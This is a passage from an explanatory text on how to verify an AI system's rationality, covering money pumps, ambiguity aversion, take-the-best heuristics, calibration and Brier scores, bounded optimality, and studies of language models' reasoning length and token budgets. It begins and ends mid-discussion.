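The job candidate could use the same defence and claim that "a full professorship, less $20, when I could have kept it for free" is a different outcome from "a full professorship, less $20", and that they dislike the first more. Gustafsson responds that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory, because someone has to decide which differences a rational agent may care about.

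An expected-utility test therefore rules out behaviour only once the verifier has fixed what counts as an outcome. A description that is too coarse can also make sensible behaviour look irrational. A security robot that patrols three rooms in a circle uses electricity to return to where it started, but this isn't a money pump, because its task is the patrol. For a purchasing system, an outcome might be the goods delivered, the delivery date and the money left. The verifier should settle these details before seeing any choices, since adding more afterwards can explain away almost any failure.

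### Ambiguity aversion

Many people violate expected utility theory because they prefer known odds to unknown ones. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) adapts an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns contain red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, but the system isn't told how many are red in the second. Someone draws a ball from each. The system can choose a ticket that pays $100 if the first ball is red, one that pays $100 if the second is red, or one that pays $100 if the second is black.

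An ambiguity-averse system prefers the first ticket to each of the others. No single credence explains this, because preferring the first ticket to the second implies a credence below 0.5 that the second ball is red, and preferring it to the third implies a credence below 0.5 that the second ball is black. The two credences would add up to less than 1.

Several theories allow this preference by weakening the axioms, usually independence or completeness:

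- Maxmin expected utility gives the system a range of probabilities and evaluates each option by its worst case. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, both tickets on that urn count as a 30% chance of winning.
- Alpha-maxmin expected utility takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases.
- Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up to 1.
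- In Truman Bewley's theory, the system prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability in the range. Its preferences are therefore incomplete.

A finite set of choices can refute some of these theories too. Suppose a system prefers a known 45% chance of $100 to the ticket on red from the second urn, and prefers a known 50% chance of $100 to the ticket on black. The known chances it would value the same as the two tickets then add up to less than 95%, which refutes expected utility but not maxmin.

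If the system instead prefers the ticket on red to a known 55% chance and the ticket on black to a known 50% chance, it values the two tickets like known chances that add up to more than 105%. This is inconsistent with maxmin, because the worst-case chances of red and black never add up to more than 100%. Alpha-maxmin allows both patterns, so it is harder to refute.

Elga and Gustafsson argue that ambiguity aversion also leads to money pumps. Suppose the system holds the ticket on red from the first urn, and will learn only whether the two balls have the same colour. If the colours match, the tickets on red from the two urns pay the same, so the system has no reason to prefer either. If the colours differ, suppose it considers the ticket on the second urn at least as good. The system prefers its own ticket now, but knows that it won't once it learns whether the colours match.

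A trader could exploit this by promising that, after the announcement, they will offer the system the ticket on the second urn plus one cent in exchange for its current ticket. The system knows it would accept. If it now prefers its current ticket strongly enough, it pays two cents to cancel the offer, although it could have kept that ticket for free.

A system that ranks the tickets the other way faces the same reversal with tickets on black, because when the colours differ, a ticket on black from the second urn pays exactly when a ticket on red from the first does. The proof assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, and that the system ignores possibilities it has ruled out, so it does not cover Bewley's theory, which allows incomplete preferences. A system could also avoid the loss by planning to refuse the later swap and keeping to the plan.

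### What a failure shows

A verifier has to consider whether conflicting choices should be judged together before drawing any conclusion from a failure. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Kim describes an experiment in which most students preferred a job with a $36,500 salary and 5 days' holiday to one with $31,500 and 15 days. But when they were asked to name the salary that would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as the second job, most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies the opposite preference.

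Kim argues that people often construct preferences for the decision at hand, and that rationality requires consistency within one decision problem, not across all of them. Preferences that change with the question format are therefore weaker evidence of a fault than preferences that conflict within one task. These changes still matter if other people can choose the format, because a trader could exploit them by asking for a choice when buying and a price when selling.

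If the conflict lies within one task, the conclusion depends on which view the verifier accepts.

| View | What the verifier may infer from a failure |
|---|---|
| Gustafsson's | The system's preferences are irrational, even if nobody ever exploits them |
| Yudkowsky's | In some situations, the system will waste something it values |
| Rabinowicz's | The system is at risk if it decides on each offer separately |
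| That of critics who reject completeness | The system may have preferential gaps, which need not cause any loss |
| That of supporters of weaker axioms | Expected utility does not describe the system, but a weaker theory may |

A verifier can help decide between these interpretations by running the money pump. The verifier announces all the offers in advance, lets the system respond, and checks whether it ends up with something worse than it could have kept by declining every offer. The verifier should run the test both in one session and across several, since a system may keep to a plan only while it can see the plan. A loss would be evidence of a practical fault on any of these views, provided the verifier has described the outcomes correctly. Avoiding a loss would show only that this sequence of offers did not exploit the system.

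## Can a system be judged by how well its methods fit its environment?

Ecological rationality evaluates a system's decisions by their results in the world, whereas coherence and expected-utility checks compare its answers with each other. Under the ecological standard, a method that ignores most of the evidence can be more rational than one that weighs all of it, if it gets better results where people use it.

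### Satisficing

In the 1950s, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that people and machines rarely have the information or computing power to find the best option. He proposed satisficing instead, in which a system sets an aspiration level (the minimum that would be good enough), looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that level.

Suppose a purchasing system has to buy a laptop. Prices are spread evenly between €400 and €600, and each quote costs €5. If the system accepts the first price below €450, it will on average get four quotes and pay €425 for the laptop, or €445 including the quotes. In a market where no seller charges less than €480, the same rule would keep the system searching forever.

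Simon thought a theory of rationality should consider both the limits of the decision-maker and the structure of its environment. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed the second part. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) call a heuristic (a simple decision rule) ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of an environment.

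One example is a decision tree for heart-attack patients that uses at most three questions. A patient with a systolic blood pressure below 91 is high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is low risk, and an older one is high risk only if they have an abnormally fast heartbeat. The tree leaves out most of the measurements hospitals take, but it classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

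### Coherence and correspondence

*The uses and abuses of the coherence* (Polonioli, 2015) describes the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's distinction between two ways to evaluate a judgment, coherence and correspondence. He used "coherence" to mean consistency among a person's judgments, which includes more than probabilistic coherence. Correspondence is agreement between a judgment and the fact it is about.

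A system can be coherent and badly wrong, like a model that always predicts rain in the Sahara. But if a system gives rain a credence of 0.2 and no rain 0.7 on a day that stays dry, its credences are fairly close to the truth even though they are incoherent, since they don't add up to 1.

Todd and Gigerenzer argue that heuristics exist to produce good decisions rather than coherent ones. They object that many claims about human irrationality rest only on violations of logic or probability theory, with no evidence that the people involved decide badly in real life. This is a good reason to measure performance directly, but coherence still matters when incoherence itself causes losses, as it does for a bookmaker whose customers can combine bets.

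Correspondence is harder to apply to preferences, which cannot match the facts as beliefs can. Polonioli notes that some researchers have stretched the term to include speed, use of little information and even evolutionary fitness, and suggests contrasting rule-based with goal-based rationality instead. A verifier therefore needs a stated goal for any ecological test of choices.

### Take-the-best

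The best-known heuristic in this research is take-the-best. It predicts which of two things has the higher value on some measure, such as which of two towns is larger, using yes-or-no clues called cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, set it out as three rules:

1. Look through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two things differ.
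3. Choose the one for which that cue is positive.

A cue's validity is the number of correct inferences it gives divided by the number of inferences it allows. Suppose a system knows five towns, from A (the largest) to E (the smallest).

| Cue | Towns that have it | Correct inferences | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| University | A, B, D | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Football team | A, B, E | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
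| Motorway | A, C, D | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |

The university cue, for example, separates six pairs of towns. It is wrong only about C and D, because D has a university but C is larger.

The system now compares two new towns, F and G. Neither has an airport, so it moves on to universities. F has one and G does not, so it chooses F and stops. It never checks for a football team or a motorway. If G has both and F has neither, a method that counted the cues in favour of each town would have chosen G by two to one.

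### Why ignoring information can help

Researchers call it a less-is-more effect when extra information or computation makes a method less accurate, even if it costs nothing. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these effects with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the truth and the method's estimate averaged over all the samples of data it might have seen. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

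Suppose 60% of a shop's customers return, and a system must estimate this rate from four customers. If it uses the share of the four who returned, its estimate is unbiased, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.06. If it ignores the data and always estimates 50%, its estimate has no variance, and its expected squared error is its squared bias, 0.1² = 0.01, a sixth as large.

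With 24 customers the two methods are equally good, and with more customers the first is better. If the true rate were 90%, the first method would be better even with a single customer. Whether ignoring the data helps therefore depends on both the environment and the amount of data.

Flexible methods have the same problem on a larger scale. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More complex curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve (a degree-4 polynomial) predicted other days best. The more complex curves had also fitted random variation in the sample.

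Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how cues depend on each other. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that accounts for these dependencies when ordering the cues. This version fits known data better, but take-the-best predicted better in one artificial environment and worse in another. Take-the-best had no bias in either, and variance explained almost all of the difference between the two methods both times.

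The formula applies to squared error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bias and variance do not simply add up when every mistake counts the same, as in choosing the larger of two towns. So the formula explains why simple methods can outperform complex ones, but it does not give take-the-best's exact error rate.

Less-is-more effects are consistent with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that a rational agent should never turn down free information. The theorem applies to an agent that conditionalises and evaluates the information by its own credences, and a method that estimates weights from a small sample does not do this. Todd and Gigerenzer themselves report that simple heuristics performed only nearly as well as sophisticated Bayesian methods.

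### The comparison across 20 environments

Gigerenzer's group tested take-the-best on 20 real datasets, with tasks such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The main rival was multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the known data and adds up the results. Dawes's rule counts the cues for and against each option. Minimalist works like take-the-best but looks at the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer report these averages:

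| Method | Correct on new data | Correct on known data | Cues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

Regression was the most accurate on data it had already seen, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while take-the-best's fell by four. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression. Take-the-best was in fact slightly more accurate on new data, and it used less than a third of the information.

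Minimalist picks cues at random, so it can choose F over G on one cue, G over H on another and H over F on a third. It can therefore fail a transitivity test, yet it was only three points less accurate than regression on new data.

Regression is not a very strong rival, and variance can also be reduced without ignoring cues. Ridge regression, for example, keeps all the cues but shrinks their weights. In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with more flexible methods, including a neural network, at choosing the larger city. The flexible methods did better when they could learn from more than about 40% of the cities.

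However, Chater and colleagues had tested every method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favours methods that overfit. In 2006, Brighton repeated the comparison but tested the methods only on new cities. This changed the winner, with take-the-best now more accurate than all its rivals at every sample size.

### Turning the idea into a test

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a task that a retailer might give to an AI system, which is to predict which customers are still active. Experienced managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months is inactive. This rule turned out to be more accurate than a sophisticated statistical model. A verifier could test an AI system against it as follows:

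1. Name the environments, such as the customers of three particular shops over the past two years.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the share of customers the system classifies correctly.
3. Choose the rival methods, including the nine-month rule and a good statistical model.
4. Let every method learn from the first year, then compare them on the second.

The verifier should make the first three choices before seeing any results, because each can change the verdict. For example, a study of seven investment problems compared 14 methods designed to find the best portfolio with a rule that divides the money equally among the available funds. The equal-division rule ranked first on one measure of returns, second on the amount of trading required, and fifth on returns relative to risk.

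The test needs no access to the system's code, but it needs enough cases. Suppose two methods are tested on the same 1,000 customers, and for 200 of them one method is right and the other is wrong. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a three-point lead, like take-the-best's over regression, would barely be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

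### Calibration and proper scoring rules

If a system states credences, counting only right and wrong answers discards information, because credences of 0.51 and 0.99 would count as the same prediction. Calibration uses the credences themselves. A system is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.7 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other credence.

To check calibration, a verifier groups answers with similar credences and compares the average credence in each group with the share of claims that came true. Each group needs many cases, because even with 100 independent claims at 0.7, the share that comes true will typically differ from 70% by four or five points through chance alone.

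A system can be well calibrated without being very informative. If it rains on half of all days, a system that always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. A system that forecasts 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The second system is far more useful, and it has a better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.25, where lower is better).

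The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence. If its credence is p and it reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is smallest when q equals p, and the last does not depend on the report. The average absolute difference between the report and the truth is not a proper rule. At a credence of 0.7, an honest report has an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 1 has an expected error of 0.3. A developer who selected systems by this measure would reward overconfidence.

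All these measures need true outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Andrews and Sarkar could check the coherence of stock forecasts ten years ahead, but nobody can score their accuracy before 2035. Outcomes can also be missing in a systematic way. A bank learns whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them, so it cannot tell how accurate its system was about the applicants it rejected.

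### Which environments count?

Suppose system X diagnoses 80% of patients correctly in one hospital and 60% in another, while system Y gets 70% right in both. If the test draws 60% of its patients from the first hospital, X scores 72% and Y scores 70%. If it draws 40% from there, X scores 68% and Y still scores 70%. The ranking of the same two systems therefore depends on the mix of patients.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that the situations in an experiment should represent the subjects' natural environment, just as the subjects should represent the population. A verifier could apply this to an AI system already in use by drawing test cases at random from its records. A new product has no records, so the verifier has to predict how people will use it.

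Even real data may cover too narrow a range of conditions. Todd and Gigerenzer describe an experiment in which researchers picked companies to invest in simply because people had heard of them. These portfolios matched and often beat those of professional stock pickers, but Todd and Gigerenzer admit that the trial was short. It tested the rule in only one period, which may have been unusually good for famous companies.

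The environment can also change after the test. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple methods still work well when the environment changes, because the most important cues tend to stay important. This is plausible for rainfall, but a method that relies on one cue has no other cue to correct it if that one stops working. People may also respond to the system, like the drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars. A verifier therefore has to repeat the test during deployment.

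Language models could help by generating large numbers of test environments. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a model invent everyday prediction problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they consume, and supply the data. In about 10,000 problems with one input, roughly 75% of the relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. They compared the generated problems with real datasets and found similar statistical patterns.

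They then trained neural networks on these problems, and the networks predicted human behaviour in 15 experiments better than several established psychological models. The aim was to explain how people learn, not to grade AI systems. If a verifier used generated problems for grading, a language model might do unusually well on problems written by itself or by a similar model. The verifier would still need real cases to check the result.

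### Finding a good method and measuring one

Todd and Gigerenzer compare theories that assume unlimited reasoning to belief in demons, a reference to the all-knowing intelligence that the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska and colleagues (2018) apply the same criticism to ecological rationality, which Todd and Gigerenzer defend. They argue that acquiring a well-adapted set of heuristics is computationally intractable in general, so the theory may also require unrealistic powers.

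Twenty cues can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways. Take-the-best avoids searching through these orders by ranking each cue separately, which is quick but does not always give the best order. Todd and Gigerenzer also acknowledge that decision trees like the one for heart-attack patients can take a lot of computation to build, although they are easy to use.

A verifier can reply that the test only has to measure how well a method fits its environment, not find a method that fits. Applying a given cue order to 1,000 pairs of towns takes a computer a fraction of a second. This answers the objection for verification, but the test can show only that a system does better than the named rivals, not that no better method exists. Developers still have to find a good method, and Otworowska and colleagues' argument gives them no assurance that they will.

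### When more reasoning hurts

In several of the tests described earlier, reasoning before answering made language models more consistent. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning can also make their answers worse. The paper theorizes that a system that cannot tell how reliable its evidence is should stop after considering a few strong cues. Under certain conditions, such a system would make exactly the same choices as take-the-best.

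Seven models answered 45 questions five times at each of five reasoning lengths, from none to unlimited, for a total of 7,875 responses. Some questions involved deep uncertainty, such as forecasts of one-off events and open-ended dilemmas, and others were controls with definite answers. On the uncertain questions, longer reasoning reduced accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5. The controls showed no such drop.

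The effect was clear in the more capable open models and less certain in the two frontier systems. It was absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Bogdan registered the prediction and the threshold for success before collecting the data, which makes the overall result more credible.

The meaning of "accuracy" is less clear. One of Bogdan's examples of an uncertain question is how a hospital should decide which of two patients gets its only ventilator. This question has no settled answer, so a score depends on the grading scheme rather than on a fact about the world. The results would be stronger evidence of a less-is-more effect if they also held for forecasts that someone could later check. A verifier can treat each reasoning length as a separate method and compare them all on the kinds of question people will ask.

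## Can it be shown that a system makes the best use of limited computation?

Researchers have proved that some very simple programs make the best possible use of the machine they run on. Nobody has such a proof for a language model. A verifier can still show that a model is not optimal by finding a better program for the same machine, and can measure how much worse the model performs than particular programs.

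### Type II rationality

In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. Type I does not account for the resources used in thinking. He defined type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

Suppose a chess program has a fixed time for each move and searches by examining positions that could follow. To be type II rational, it must examine whichever positions lead it to the best move it could have found in that time. But working out which positions those are also takes time, often more than the search itself. To limit this planning, the program has to decide how long to plan, and then how long to spend on that decision. Thorstad calls this the regress problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*.

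Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating programs instead of single deliberations. A designer chooses the program before any game begins. The program can use a crude rule for deciding which positions to examine, as long as no other program would do better over all the games it might play. Finding that program may take an enormous amount of computation, but the designer does this work, and the standard does not count it.

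The table compares the four notions of rationality that Russell and Subramanian discuss. They treat type II rationality as the metalevel kind.

| Notion | What must be the best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The action at every instant | Real machines cannot compute it in time |
| Calculative rationality | The action the system eventually returns | It may come far too late |
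| Metalevel rationality | The computations behind each decision, and the resulting action | Choosing the computations takes computation |
| Bounded optimality | The program | Somebody has to find it |

Thorstad's other paradox is that it sometimes seems rational for a limited agent to act irrationally after deliberating rationally. Under bounded optimality, a verifier can accept this, so one bad decision is not enough to fail a system. The best chess program for a small computer will sometimes play a bad move, because any program that avoided that move would lose more in other positions than it gained.

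### Bounded-optimal programs

Write M for the machine and L for the set of all programs it can run. A program is bounded-optimal if it achieves

max over programs l in L of Σ p(E) × U(what happens when l runs on M in environment E).

The sum covers every environment E in the chosen class, and p(E) is the probability of E. U is a utility function over everything that happens, so it includes the effects of delay. The designer supplies U, and the program does not need to contain a representation of it.

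At least one program always meets this standard, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer that plays tournament chess and has 8 megabytes of program memory, which can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs. At least one of these has the best expected result, but nobody knows which.

Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman showing that players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states have an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round.

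### A case with a proof

Russell and Subramanian proved bounded optimality for programs that consist of a list of decision procedures. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its advice. The program runs the procedures in order. When time runs out, it follows the advice of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

If the deadline is known, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. If each second of running time lowers the value of the answer by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. When the deadline is random, a list of procedures can do better than any single one, because a quick procedure provides an answer in case the slow one doesn't finish.

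In one of their examples, procedure A takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. Running a worse procedure after a better one never helps, so only seven programs need checking. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a machine twice as fast.

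| Program | Expected quality | On a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| A, then B | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| A, then C | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| B, then C | 0.250 | 0.455 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.250 | 0.435 |

Four programs are bounded-optimal on the original machine, but only one of them, B followed by C, is still optimal on the faster machine. A proof of bounded optimality therefore applies only to a specific machine, and the program may no longer be optimal after a hardware upgrade.

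The larger example is a simulated mail sorter that reads postcodes with neural networks. Networks that take longer to run are more accurate. One that takes a second is 59% accurate, and one that takes three seconds is 93% accurate. The next letter arrives at a random time, and if no network has finished by then, the machine has to send the current letter to the reject bin.

Russell and Subramanian gave the sorter 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. These can form about a trillion lists. Their algorithm builds the best list from shorter ones, which takes on the order of a million steps. The sorter did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best list achieved about 7% more utility per second than the best single network on the same hardware. It rejected fewer letters and handled more variable arrival times better.

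The proof assumes that the designer knows each procedure's quality. If a learning algorithm has to estimate these qualities and find the procedures from examples, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose each learned procedure's quality is within 0.01 of the best possible for its running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the true value. The resulting program is then at most 0.03 worse than the bounded-optimal one. Both conditions hold only with high probability, so the guarantee does too.

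A verifier would want this kind of result for a real system, but this one depends on the very simple form of the programs. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger sets of programs.

### Allowing a faster machine

They therefore also propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in running time, as the usual way of comparing algorithms does. A program meets this standard if some fixed speed-up of its machine would make it at least as good as every rival running at the original speed. The main version compares programs by their worst results, and the comparison has to hold only in environments above some level of complexity.

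With procedures A, B and C, one such program needs no information about the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches a quality of 0.2 within one second and 0.7 within four. On the original machine, A followed by B takes two seconds to reach 0.2 and seven to reach 0.5. The first program on the faster machine therefore does at least as well as A followed by B on the original at every deadline, and so for any distribution of deadlines.

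A designer can prove that a program has this property, but test results can't refute it. If the program loses to a rival, the tested environments may have been too simple to count, or the program may need a larger speed-up. Tests also can't refute the claim that a program is a logical inductor, because logical inductors can perform arbitrarily badly at first. The property is of limited use to a buyer unless the designer states the speed-up. A program that needs a machine a thousand times as fast to match its rivals may have the property but is a poor choice for the buyer's machine.

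### The value of a computation

Lieder (2020) describes resource rationality as a translation of bounded optimality into a theory of human thinking. In the formula that Lieder and Griffiths give, the resource-rational strategy is the one that achieves

max over available strategies h of ( expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of running h ).

How much a strategy gives up by using computation depends on how long it runs, what resources it occupies and what those resources would be worth elsewhere. *Rational use of cognitive resources*, an earlier account of the method, proposes deriving optimal algorithms for increasingly realistic models of the mind's computational architecture, which psychologists can compare with what people do. A verifier of an AI system instead checks whether the system's own strategy is optimal.

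The same idea applies to each step of thinking. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the computation's cost. A system should continue computing only while some available computation has a positive value.

Suppose a system can accept a contract that will either earn or lose €100, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the gain. Accepting has an expected value of €20, and declining has a value of zero. Before deciding, the system has time to run at most two analyses, each of which costs €5 and gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Their errors are independent.

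- Before any analysis, there is a 56% chance of a favourable verdict, which would raise the credence to 0.86 and the expected value of accepting to about €71. After an unfavourable verdict, the system would decline. The expected value with the analysis is 0.56 × 71.4 = €40, an improvement of €20. The value of the analysis is therefore €15, so the system should run it.
- After a favourable verdict, a second analysis could at worst return the credence to 0.6, and the system would still accept. The analysis cannot change the decision, so its value is −€5 and the system should stop.
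- After an unfavourable verdict, the credence is 0.27. A second analysis has a 36% chance of raising it to 0.6, where accepting is worth €20. The improvement is about €7.27 and the value about €2.27, so the system should continue.

At the stated cost, the system's best policy is to analyse some contracts once and others twice, though a verifier who saw this could easily think the system was inconsistent.

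The values above cover only one step at a time. The first analysis is worth €16, because it also gives the system the option of a useful second one. With unlimited time, even a second analysis after a favourable verdict would be barely worth running, because it could lead to a third and a fourth. Calculating the exact value of a computation requires considering all the computations that might follow it, which brings back the computational burden that caused Good's regress.

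### Refuting and confirming optimality

A system is bounded-optimal only if no other program its machine could run would do better, so a single better program refutes the claim. To show that a program is better, the verifier has to run both programs on the same machine, in environments drawn from the agreed class, and collect enough results to rule out chance. In the mail sorter simulation, for example, the best list refutes any claim that a single network is optimal.

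Failing to find a better program proves very little, since the verifier can try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. To confirm that no better program exists in a given set, the verifier must either check every program, as in the table of seven, or, for a larger set, find a proof that covers all of them.

A verifier can often bound how far a system falls short of the best program without finding that program. Suppose a system answers 96% of questions correctly, and the verifier deducts three points for the computation it uses, leaving a net score of 93. If a rival program has a net score of 95, the system is at least two points below the best program. No program can score above 100, so the system is at most seven points below it. Finding a better rival would raise the lower bound, and proving that no program can answer some of the questions on this machine would reduce the upper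 bound. Such a range is weaker than a proof of optimality, but it may be enough for a buyer.

### Rational value risk

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, by Qian and He, measures one such gap in language models, which they call rational value risk. They usually draw 64 answers to each question from the same model and subtract the average utility of the answers from the utility of the best one. If 48 of the 64 answers are correct, and a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, the risk on that question is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

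The true risk compares the model with a perfectly rational answer, so the measured figure can be wrong for three reasons:

- The number of candidate answers is finite. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, 64 attempts will all fail about 53% of the time. The measured risk is then too low.
- The number of questions is finite. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is below about 0.043 with 95% confidence.
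- The verifier that scores the answers may be wrong. Repeating its judgements reduces random error but not bias. On one set of conversational tasks, the risk for Qwen2.5 72B was 0.009 when the model judged its own answers and 0.062 when another model judged them.

On MathArena, a set of hard competition problems, the risk was 0.360 for GPT-5.2, 0.248 for GPT-5.5 and 0.114 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama ranks as the most rational by this measure because it rarely produced a correct answer to any problem, so giving a typical answer instead of its best one lowered its score very little. Its average score was only 0.003, compared with about 0.49 for GPT-5.2. The risk is therefore meaningful only when read together with the average score.

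A positive risk does not refute bounded optimality either, because the measure compares the model with the best of 64 answers, chosen with the help of a verifier that may have the answer key. The model cannot use the key, and the measure does not count the computation needed to produce the extra answers.

Majority voting is a fairer comparison, because the machine can run it. When Tülu 3 8B generated several answers to each problem from the MATH benchmark and chose the most common one, its risk fell from about 0.29 with two answers to below 0.10 with 32. But 32 answers take about 16 times as much computation as two, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much extra computation the lower risk is worth.

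### Can costs explain any behaviour?

Critics can object that resource rationality excludes almost no behaviour if the verifier may choose the costs after seeing what the system does. The verifier could justify stopping early by assuming that computation has a high cost, or continuing by assuming a low one. In the contract example, stopping before the first analysis would be right if an analysis cost €25.

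*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) shows how this can happen in practice. The researchers gave four models 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle listed several variables and the results of some trials, and the model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome. It could test one pair after another, or use each trial to eliminate every pair that didn't fit.

The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were more. Elimination works especially well if the outcome is positive only when both variables are on. With 16 variables, eight of them on, a positive trial leaves 28 of the 120 possible pairs. If the outcome is instead positive when exactly one of the two is on, the same trial leaves 64 pairs. On puzzles of this kind, the Qwen models almost always kept testing pairs.

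Hu and colleagues interpret both the switch and the failure to switch as the best use of resources. Either could be, but they did not measure how much computation each strategy would have needed on the same puzzle. They also acknowledge that longer reasoning may reflect the limits of a model's attention instead of a deliberate allocation of effort. In a stronger test, researchers would instruct a model to use each strategy in turn, then compare its accuracy and token use with the results when it chooses its own strategy.

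Computation use is easier to measure in machines than in people. A verifier can count tokens, time the run or read the bill, and can set a price for computation before the test. Suppose a correct answer is worth €1, tokens cost €10 per million, and a model uses 20,000 more tokens to raise its chance of being right by 10 percentage points. The extra reasoning costs €0.20 and adds €0.10 in expected value, so it isn't worthwhile.

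If the same model is more accurate with 500 tokens than with 2,000, using 2,000 is wasteful, whatever weight is given to saving computation. The verifier can also check whether a system weighs tokens against expected benefit at the same rate in all its decisions, as in tests of revealed preference. Suppose a system uses 1,000 tokens for an expected gain of one percentage point but refuses to use 100 for an expected gain of five, when the answers are equally valuable. No single rate explains both choices. This test requires good estimates of the gains the system could have predicted at the time.

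### Effort settings

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much effort to use. If this setting determined how much an answer had to improve to justify more computation, a verifier could change it and check whether the model adjusted its reasoning sensibly. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of reasoning task.

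On arithmetic, the models used almost the same number of tokens at every setting. The differences were larger on tasks that needed long reasoning, but still modest. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training has already determined how the models divide their effort among questions.

The models did respond to difficulty. In 47 of 48 comparisons, they used more tokens on the harder kind of arithmetic problem, such as sums with three numbers instead of two. The number of tokens also correlated with how long people took on the same problems, and this correlation was almost identical at all three settings. The statistical evidence that the setting makes no difference to the correlation was inconclusive, however, with Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43. (A factor below about a third would count as moderate evidence for no difference.)

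A policy fixed in training could still be bounded-optimal, since that standard evaluates a fixed program. But a model that uses the same number of tokens at every setting can't adjust when computation becomes scarcer, so its token use won't stay optimal unless the same number happens to be best in both cases. A verifier should therefore count the tokens a model uses at each setting rather than rely on the setting's name.

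### Exams with a shared budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can divide a limited amount of reasoning among several questions. They gave each model an exam of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, along with the points for each problem and a total token budget that did not grow with the length of the exam. The model could attempt the problems in any order and skip any. To get the best score, it should favour problems that offer many points for few tokens.

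They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4. The table shows the averages. Effort is the number of tokens the model spent on a problem, and coverage is the share of problems on which it did substantial work.

| | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effort with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
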